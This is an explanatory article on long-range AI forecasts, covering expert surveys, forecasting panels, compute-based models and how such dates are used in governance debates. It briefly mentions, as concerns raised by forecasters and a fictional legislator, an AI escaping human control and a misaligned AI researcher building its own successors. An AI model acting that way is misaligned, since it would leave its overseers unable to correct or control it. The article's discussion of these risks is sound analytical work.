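# Long-range AI forecasts and their use in present AI governance

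## What long-range AI forecasts are and how they enter policy arguments

A long-range AI forecast is an estimate of what AI will be able to do, or how it will have affected society, ten or more years from now. AI researchers, economists, forecasting platforms and technology companies all make these forecasts, and for years many of the best-known ones centred on the middle of this century. People then use them to argue about present policy. A legislator may argue that machines able to do all human work could arrive by 2050, so the country should start building a regulator today. An opponent may answer that anything so distant can wait, and that rules passed now would only hold back useful products. Both are making a forecast and adding several further claims to it, perhaps without noticing.

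### Timelines as distributions

In AI forecasting, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. The forecaster divides 100 per cent of the probability among the possible years and the chance that it never arrives. The *median* is the year by which the forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance of arrival. The *mode* is the single most likely year. The *early tail* is the small share of probability on years well before the median. A common measure of spread is the 80 per cent interval, which runs from the year by which arrival has a 10 per cent chance to the year by which it has a 90 per cent chance.

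The mode, the median and the ends of the 80 per cent interval can lie far apart in one person's forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses an early-2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. The forecast is lopsided because the event cannot happen earlier than now but could happen much later. A listener who hears only "four years" will probably picture a range of three to five years, which is much narrower than Kokotajlo's.

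Different parts of a forecast's probability distribution support different policies. An official deciding whether to keep an emergency plan should look at the early tail, since a 10 per cent chance of a very disruptive event within a few years can justify one. The median matters more to someone designing a training programme whose benefits take twenty years to arrive and depend on today's occupations lasting that long. A wide spread is a reason to prefer rules that a legislature can tighten or drop as evidence comes in. So two people can quote the same forecast, one for its tail and the other for its median, and seem to disagree about the facts when they don't.

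### What the forecasts are about

Long-range AI forecasts give dates for quite different events, so a date means little unless the event is specified. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosest term, refers to AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter test. The system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

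High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) are terms from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so the two ought to arrive at about the same time, but the median years were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap should not reflect a wait for employers to adopt the machines, although Sarma and colleagues describe it that way. Grace and colleagues concede that some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Even so, it would be a mistake to cite 2116 as the year in which human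 jobs will disappear.

HLMI also has more than one definition. An older survey defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a far lower bar than doing every task more cheaply than people can. Two mid-century dates for HLMI may therefore refer to quite different machines.

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. It is a higher level of capability than any of these, and forecasters disagree about how quickly it would follow them.

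None of these thresholds is sharp. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain that hikers are climbing. The cloud is useful for planning from the valley, but much less useful once the mist thickens and the hikers can't agree whether they are inside it. That stage may have begun, since a piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best existing systems already count as AGI.

Even with a sharp definition, a forecaster must choose which moment to forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows; and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps can be long, as in American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They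 can also be short, because companies distribute software over the internet. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The choice of stage matters for policy. A model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous even before it is widely used, so security measures have to be timed to the first stage, whereas labour policy can usually wait for signs of the third. In RAND's 2024 war games about AGI, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

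### Where expected dates stand in late 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much earlier since 2020. That year, the median on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033, as Sarma and colleagues report, though the site's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. An older study, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The earliest forecasts have moved closer still since early 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that, barring a deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could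 have only one. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, in the sense of human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May 2026, is at the late end. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. For superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, the year was 2047. Including the 20 per cent chance of no such agreement this century moves the experts' overall median, by rough interpolation, into the later 2050s.

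### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

Some documents with a future year in their titles are scenarios or plans rather than forecasts. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, sorts such studies by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. In the AI debate, these categories roughly correspond to forecasts, scenarios and plans, and each supports a different sort of conclusion.

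The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. Policymakers can test their proposals against these scenarios without knowing how likely each one is. If a proposed law would fail in one of the five plausible futures, its drafters have found a weakness, but they need a forecast to judge how much it is worth spending to fix it.

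*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that also aims for predictive accuracy, and it disclaims any recommendation. Many readers took the title as a firm date, so in November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Their next large project, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes what they think should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Quoting the title as a forecast of superintelligence in 2040 therefore misreads it. A plan also contains a judgement that its target is worth the sacrifices involved, which forecasting skill cannot supply.

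### From a date to a recommendation

An argument that starts with a forecast and ends with a policy needs five steps, whether or not the person making it spells them all out:

1. A forecast: AI of a stated kind will arrive by certain years with certain probabilities.
2. A claim about stakes: its arrival would do great good or great harm.
3. A claim about lead time or irreversibility: a safeguard takes years to build, or some mistakes allow no second try, so waiting has a price.
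4. A claim that a given measure would help.
5. A recommendation to adopt that measure now, at its actual cost and in preference to other uses of the same effort.

Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They believe companies are not on track to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that letting a misaligned one build its own successors would be disastrous. Because they expect so little time, they call for a pause or a marked slowing of frontier development, ideally across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement. A reader could accept the 2027 forecast and still reject the pause, for instance because rivals abroad would continue development.

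An invented case shows how many points people can disagree on. In 2027, two members of a parliamentary committee, Okafor and Lindqvist, are considering whether to create an agency to license the training of the largest AI models. They accept the same forecast for AI that can do all human work: a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 22 per cent by 2035, 38 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2045.

Okafor and Lindqvist may disagree immediately about the stakes. Okafor fears that such AI could escape human control or give lasting power to whoever owns it. Lindqvist expects a change more like electrification. It would hurt many people, but problems could be corrected along the way, so Lindqvist sees little need to set up an agency in advance.

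Even if Lindqvist accepts that, the two can still disagree about lead time. Okafor thinks it will take eight years to pass the law, hire inspectors and learn how to test the models. An agency begun in 2027 would then be ready in 2035, with a 22 per cent chance that the AI arrives first, and a five-year delay would raise that to 38 per cent. Lindqvist thinks three years would be enough, so the committee could wait until 2032, see how the technology develops, and still have an agency ready in 2035. An agency begun at once would be ready by 2030 and cut the risk to 10 per cent. On Lindqvist's estimate, then, waiting five years adds 12 percentage points of risk, compared with 16 on Okafor's, and may lead to a better law. In general, if F(t) is the probability of arrival by year t, a safeguard begun in year s with a lead time of L years has a probability F(s + L) of coming too late, and a delay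 of d years adds F(s + L + d) − F(s + L). The median arrival date doesn't enter this calculation unless one of the two completion dates falls on it.

The proposal can still fail at the fourth step, even if they agree on everything so far. If licensing would merely drive the largest training runs to other countries, urgency is no argument for it. Even if they both think it would work, Lindqvist may prefer to spend the money on safety research, or give more weight to the medical advances that licensing would delay. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about real decision-makers, noting that a government official and a venture capitalist with identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because they differ in their values, constraints and tolerance for risk.

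Lindqvist could instead have opened by saying that this sort of AI is decades away. That is also a forecast, though it sounds like a refusal to speculate, and it needs a definition, a date and evidence as much as Okafor's does. A late median wouldn't be enough to support doing nothing. Lindqvist would also have to show that the chance of such AI arriving before a safeguard could be ready is too small to act on. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the researchers' combined forecast had a median of 2047 for HLMI but gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027.

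Confident forecasts of late dates have also failed recently. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematics may be a special case because proofs are easier to check than most kinds of work, so this 28-year error doesn't show that forecasts of AGI around 2050 are wrong by a similar amount. But it does make it hard to treat "AGI is decades away" as the cautious default assumption.

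## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Most of the mid-century dates in the policy debate come from surveys of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three numbers rather than a full probability distribution. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's numbers, combine the curves and read off a median year. Every step involves a choice, and some choices move the result by decades.

### How three numbers become a median year

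AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-documented surveys. For the 2023 round, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and paid participants $50 each. In all, 2,778 people responded. They know the technology well, but few specialise in forecasting it, and only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

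The team asked its timing questions in two forms and randomly assigned each respondent to one. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely. In the fixed-years form, they gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each form yields three points on the same curve, so a group with settled views should produce roughly the same curve either way.

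*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave median answers of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. The typical respondent therefore reached even odds after 20 years in the first group and after 40 years in the second.

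A difference like this, caused by a question's form rather than its content, is called a *framing effect*. Grace and colleagues found it in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. By their calculation, the two groups in the 2023 survey reached even odds after 17 and 34 years, or in about 2040 and 2057. The published median of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups' answers.

Grace and colleagues then turned each person's three points into a full curve. They used a gamma distribution, a standard lopsided curve with two adjustable parameters. Two parameters are enough to match two points exactly but usually not three, so they chose the curve with the smallest total squared error in the probabilities. Adamczewski objects that this measure treats a miss of five percentage points near 99 per cent as no worse than the same miss near 50 per cent, although near 99 per cent it is a much bigger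 change of belief. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, which reduced the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000. When Adamczewski substituted curves that pass through all three points, however, the combined result hardly changed.

Aggregation, the last step, matters much more. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability of arrival by year t, and there are N respondents, then Grace and colleagues' combined forecast is the average

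F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the headline year is the first in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent. Averaging the years themselves would be hopeless, because a few respondents write in enormous numbers. For full automation of labour (FAOL), the mean answer to the 50 per cent question was about 784,000 years.

An analyst could instead take the median respondent's probability in each year. The two methods give different results when opinion is lopsided or split, and for FAOL it is both. Most respondents gave it almost no chance of happening by 2040, while a few gave it a high chance. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near zero and another near 100 per cent. When half of a group is sure of something and the other half is sure of the opposite, the average is near 50 per cent, which hardly anyone in the group believes. The FAOL median of 2116 is therefore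 a poor guide to what a typical researcher believes.

Adamczewski's preferred summary merges the HLMI and FAOL answers and follows the median respondent. It gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. The 50 per cent date is 26 years later than the famous 2047, though both come from the same questionnaires. Adamczewski doesn't claim that the later date is right, and reports only moderate confidence in merging the two questions and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The range of opinion may be a more useful finding, since the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent.

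### What researchers have answered since 2012

Müller and Bostrom ran their poll in 2012 and 2013. They used the looser of the two definitions of HLMI in the previous section. Besides giving even odds by 2040 to 2050, the median respondent gave a nine in ten chance by 2075. AI Impacts has used its stricter wording in each of its rounds:

| Year of survey | Respondents | Median year for HLMI | Median year for FAOL | Gap |
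| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over those fourteen months the team also expanded its respondent pool from two venues to six, but that doesn't seem to explain the shift, since respondents from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else.

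Other answers in the same surveys make the thirteen-year move harder to interpret. In both 2022 and 2023, the team asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and the expected dates for these came forward by only one year on average. A change of pace should shift distant dates more than near ones, but probably not thirteen times as much. The team had also asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016. Researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of those to take longer than the 2016 respondents had, even though the expected date for machines doing everything came closer. Many respondents seem not to base their HLMI date on their views about particular tasks, and may instead be reporting something closer to a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

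AI Impacts has since surveyed another 1,580 researchers, in 2024. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a yearly forecasting survey that anyone can take online. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the 2023 figure from published researchers. The gap is partly due to definition, since this version of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks and needs no robots. It must also be partly because people who seek out such a survey tend to expect fast progress.

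### The 69-year gap

As the previous section explained, HLMI and FAOL should be nearly the same event, but their 2023 medians are 69 years apart. Differences in expertise can't explain the gap, because the team assigned the questions to respondents at random. The gap has exceeded sixty years in every survey.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before reaching the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. The second difference seems the more promising explanation, because people who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate are likely to give a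 late date for automating all jobs. The HLMI question refers to "every task" without giving examples, so respondents may think of the kind of tasks that computers already do.

That account doesn't settle which date deserves more trust. Concrete examples might correct a careless first impression, or they might fix attention on a few exotic cases. The commentary *AI Impacts Survey* says the contrast "makes no sense" and favours the task question, arguing that researchers are probably thinking more clearly about it. Another part of the 2023 survey offers some support. The team asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and projected the same rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is hardly independent evidence, though, because the projection depends on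 respondents' own sense of how much remains to be done.

Adamczewski found that people report the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date. An advocate of urgent rules can accurately cite the survey's HLMI date of 2047, while an opponent can accurately cite the same survey's FAOL date of 2116. Anyone who uses one date should also give the other.

### Did the wrong people answer?

About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey, and *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presents the results. One reader objected that researchers with no worries about AI may not have opened the survey, and that their answers would have been different. If so, the published figures represent only researchers who find the subject interesting.

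In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) replies that the response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An older analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent but an expected rate of around 10 per cent for mailings to more than 20,000 people. This answers the charge that the survey was badly run, but the reader's objection remains because a survey with a normal response rate can still attract an unrepresentative group.

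Grace also notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients couldn't have known that the survey would include questions about catastrophe. About 95 per cent of those who answered any questions reached the end, more than one would expect if the questions were driving sceptics away. Grace adds that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample.

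These replies mostly support the survey's findings about risk. The best evidence on its dates is the team's comparison of respondents with non-respondents. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 per cent as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. Correcting for that would make the 2047 median slightly earlier. The same comparison can't detect differences of opinion that don't follow nationality, sex or career stage. In 2024 the team sent a link to people who declined to take part so that they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said that they disliked what such research might lead to. That is far too few to estimate how common such objections are, but it shows that some researchers stay away because of their views.

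Grace concedes a different weakness, that experts' answers change with the wording of the question. This is a more serious problem for the dates than non-response. Non-response might shift the median by a few years, whereas changing "tasks" to "occupations" shifts it by 69 years.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they are changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to do this. Its monthly surveys quantify the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

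In the wave of April and May 2026, the institute asked its AGI question in two parts. The first part produced the 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this happens, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. These percentages apply only to the futures in which the panel does agree, so to get the overall chance they have to be multiplied by 0.8:

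- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 per cent
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent

The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates the finding. On these figures, the experts see somewhat less than an even chance that a majority of the panel will agree by the end of 2050 that AGI exists.

The multiplication is only approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, and the expert with the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not have the median answer on when. The results would be exact if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, with those who gave the highest probabilities also giving the earliest years. Real panelists' rankings won't match exactly, but the true figures are probably close.

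The 2050 median is a forecast of when a majority of panelists will agree that a system meets the institute's strict definition, and the capability could come well before then. A system with the required capability would not count if a company kept it in-house or sold it at ten times the cost of human labour. Even with a qualifying product on the market, the panelists could take years to reach a majority.

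The same style of question has already caused one misunderstanding. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that this misreported the result, and the institute reworded its report. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events, which is not the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would also answer 23 per cent.

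Superforecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI by about 2050 seem to have roughly doubled in four years. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 88 superforecasters and 74 experts debated and revised their forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a chance of about one in five that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2047, which works out at half of that 80 per cent, or about 40 per cent, by 2047. The two definitions of AGI are too different for an exact comparison.

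LEAP's experts also forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will be at level 8 (a technology of the century, like electricity), 24 per cent for level 9 (of the millennium, like agriculture) and 11 per cent for level 10 (comparable to the rise of humans). Together, that is a 70 per cent chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, yet the same experts gave only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Most of them evidently expect AI to transform society well before it meets the institute's definition of AGI, so the panel's median AGI date of 2050 does not justify postponing preparation.

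These expectations are rising slowly. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The panel's record on nearer-term questions suggests that it may still be too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 33 per cent on a hard coding test by the end of 2030, but an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the poll closed.

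### What economists expect by 2050

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of jobs and incomes, which cannot be inferred from a date for AGI alone. Respondents gave their overall expectations for the American economy, as well as forecasts conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, though businesses may not yet have adopted it.

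The median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of about 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 to 2 per cent in standard official and private forecasts, and a small fall in labour-force participation, similar to what an ageing population would cause anyway. Respondents expected these mild effects even though the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 per cent.

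Even assuming rapid progress, the forecasts for 2050 stay within historical experience. Experts expected growth of around 4 per cent a year and a fall in labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62 to 55 per cent. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists as a group forecast growth of 3.5 per cent and expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 per cent of all wealth.

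It is hard to say whether these forecasts are realistic or too low. The economists cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the long delays before earlier technologies affected growth figures. But some theoretical models imply much faster growth once machines can replace labour generally. Karger and colleagues cite a model of a post-AGI economy in which productivity could grow by more than 18 per cent a year while wages collapse. They also cite a calculation that near-term AI would add only 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. No economy has yet had machines that surpass people at most tasks, so past growth rates are weak evidence of how fast such an economy would grow.

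Karger and colleagues measured how much of the experts' disagreement came from expecting different speeds of AI progress and how much came from expecting different effects from the same AI. For long-run outcomes, differences about effects accounted for more of the disagreement. Real experts thus disagree much as Okafor and Lindqvist did in the invented example, less about when highly capable AI will arrive than about what it will do.

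The groups also differed on remedies. Among the economists, 72 per cent supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37 per cent supported a universal basic income and 14 per cent supported a job guarantee. The public supported both the targeted and the sweeping measures.

### Using a survey in a policy decision

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, which is enough to refute claims that experts agree AGI is far away or agree it is close. They are much weaker evidence of the year AGI will arrive. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis, and doesn't recommend acting on the exact numbers. But Grace also points out that a government that ignores the forecasts still relies on some guess about the future when it rushes or restrains a technology.

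One practical approach is to check whether a decision would be the same under each version of the result. Suppose a labour ministry is designing a training scheme that will be worthwhile only if people still do most jobs in 2048. In the 2023 survey, the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by then is about 50 per cent based on the task question, about 20 per cent based on Adamczewski's combined curve, and slightly less than 20 per cent based on the occupation question. The risk to the scheme is therefore perhaps one in five at the least. If a risk of that size would justify a review clause, the ministry can write one now without deciding which version is right. If only a 40 per cent risk would justify it, the decision depends on which version the ministry uses, and the survey results don't show which one is right.

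The date of a survey's fieldwork deserves as much attention as its wording. Researchers answered the 2023 survey three years ago, and LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates in spring 2026, before AI systems produced a run of mathematical results that autumn. A government that planned around the 2022 survey's median of 2060 would have seen the median move thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the next survey.

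## Forecasts built from computing power and trends

A forecaster can try to calculate a date from trends in the computing power used to train AI systems, instead of asking experts for one. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Many of the mid-century dates that people still quote come from the report's median forecast of about 2050.

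Cotra was forecasting *transformative AI*, which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. For scale, training AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million.

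### The biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, as a guide to how much computation transformative AI (TAI) would need. Because there is no single right way to count the computation that "trained" a brain, the report uses six different estimates, or anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because things people build usually cost far more to make than their natural counterparts. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation so small that companies could already have afforded them, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal brains since the first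 neurons, about 10²⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

Three more anchors assume an artificial neural network somewhat larger than the brain, trained in the way engineers train networks now:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation needed for each second of the network's experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. N is the number of pieces of feedback the network needs, which grows with its size. H, the *horizon length*, is the number of seconds of experience that go into each piece of feedback. Feedback is almost immediate when predicting the next word, but might take months when learning to run a company. In Cotra's estimates, F times N is roughly 10³⁰, so a horizon of 8.8 hours (about 32,000 seconds) implies 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She considered horizons from one second to 32 years and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The last anchor, the genome, keeps the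 long horizons but assumes a network with only about 750 million adjustable parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome.

Cotra then gave each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it describes the smallest amount of computation that would be enough:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
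| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The weights, added from the top row down, reach half their total in the middle of the medium-horizon row, so 3 × 10³⁴ is a reasonable single estimate of the requirement.

### When supply meets need

Three trends make that figure attainable. According to a summary by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP.

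These trends are easiest to combine in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Halving the price of computing every 2.5 years adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Better algorithms add about the same, and growing spending adds 0.15, for a total of roughly 0.4. Cotra also expected spending to jump rapidly to $1 billion by 2025, which raises the average yearly gain from 2020 onwards to about 0.5. Computing power adjusted for better algorithms is called *effective compute*.

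If the gap between supply and need is G orders of magnitude and shrinks by g orders a year, it closes in G/g years. The gap between AlphaStar's 10²³ and 3 × 10³⁴ is about twelve orders. It would close in 24 years, in 2044, at 0.5 orders a year, or in 12 years, in 2032, at 1 order a year. Cotra's full calculation gave a later median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. It has the trends eventually level off and assigns 10 per cent of the probability to the case where even evolution's computation would not be enough. It gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

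The simple version is still good for seeing which mistakes matter:

| Gap in 2020 | Date if it closes at 0.5 orders a year | Date at 1 order a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 orders | 2038 | 2029 |
| 12 orders | 2044 | 2032 |
| 15 orders | 2050 | 2035 |

A thousandfold error in the computing requirement moves the forecast date by six years at the slower pace and three at the faster. When the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, an error of a factor of two in the pace moves the date by twelve years. Yet *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the three trends. Uncertainty about the requirement still matters, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, which is 26 years at the slower pace.

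### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors because the amount of computation that evolution or a brain used may have little bearing on what an engineered system needs. He also objected to treating new ideas as if they only reduced the computing power required. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute, describes his example of AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players in the mid-2010s. If algorithmic progress only reduced the computing power required, at roughly Cotra's rate, a team with the technology of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power. In 2006, however, researchers were only just learning how to train deep networks. Yudkowsky expected a comparable change of method to make the calculation irrelevant well before 2050.

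Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the argument allows for changes of method and doesn't depend on modern deep learning being the one that succeeds. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he made the more modest claim that the report's anchors help limit the range of reasonable dates. He argued that if repeating evolution by brute force would be enough, and that amount of computation becomes affordable this century, a forecaster needs a good reason to put most of the probability after 2100.

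This is the best use of the method, but the upper limit is less certain than it sounds. *Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin* objects that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible programs that both contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently. Having as much computing power as evolution used doesn't help much if you don't know which programs to search.

### Which inputs proved wrong

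In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She put the chance of it arriving at 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training on short horizons might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

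*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the model's inputs with what happened, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data on the years since 2020. Cotra assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson, who built a later version of the model. It grew 10.7-fold a year. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.56, so a gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in about 12 years instead of 22. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, its forecast date for AGI became 2030.

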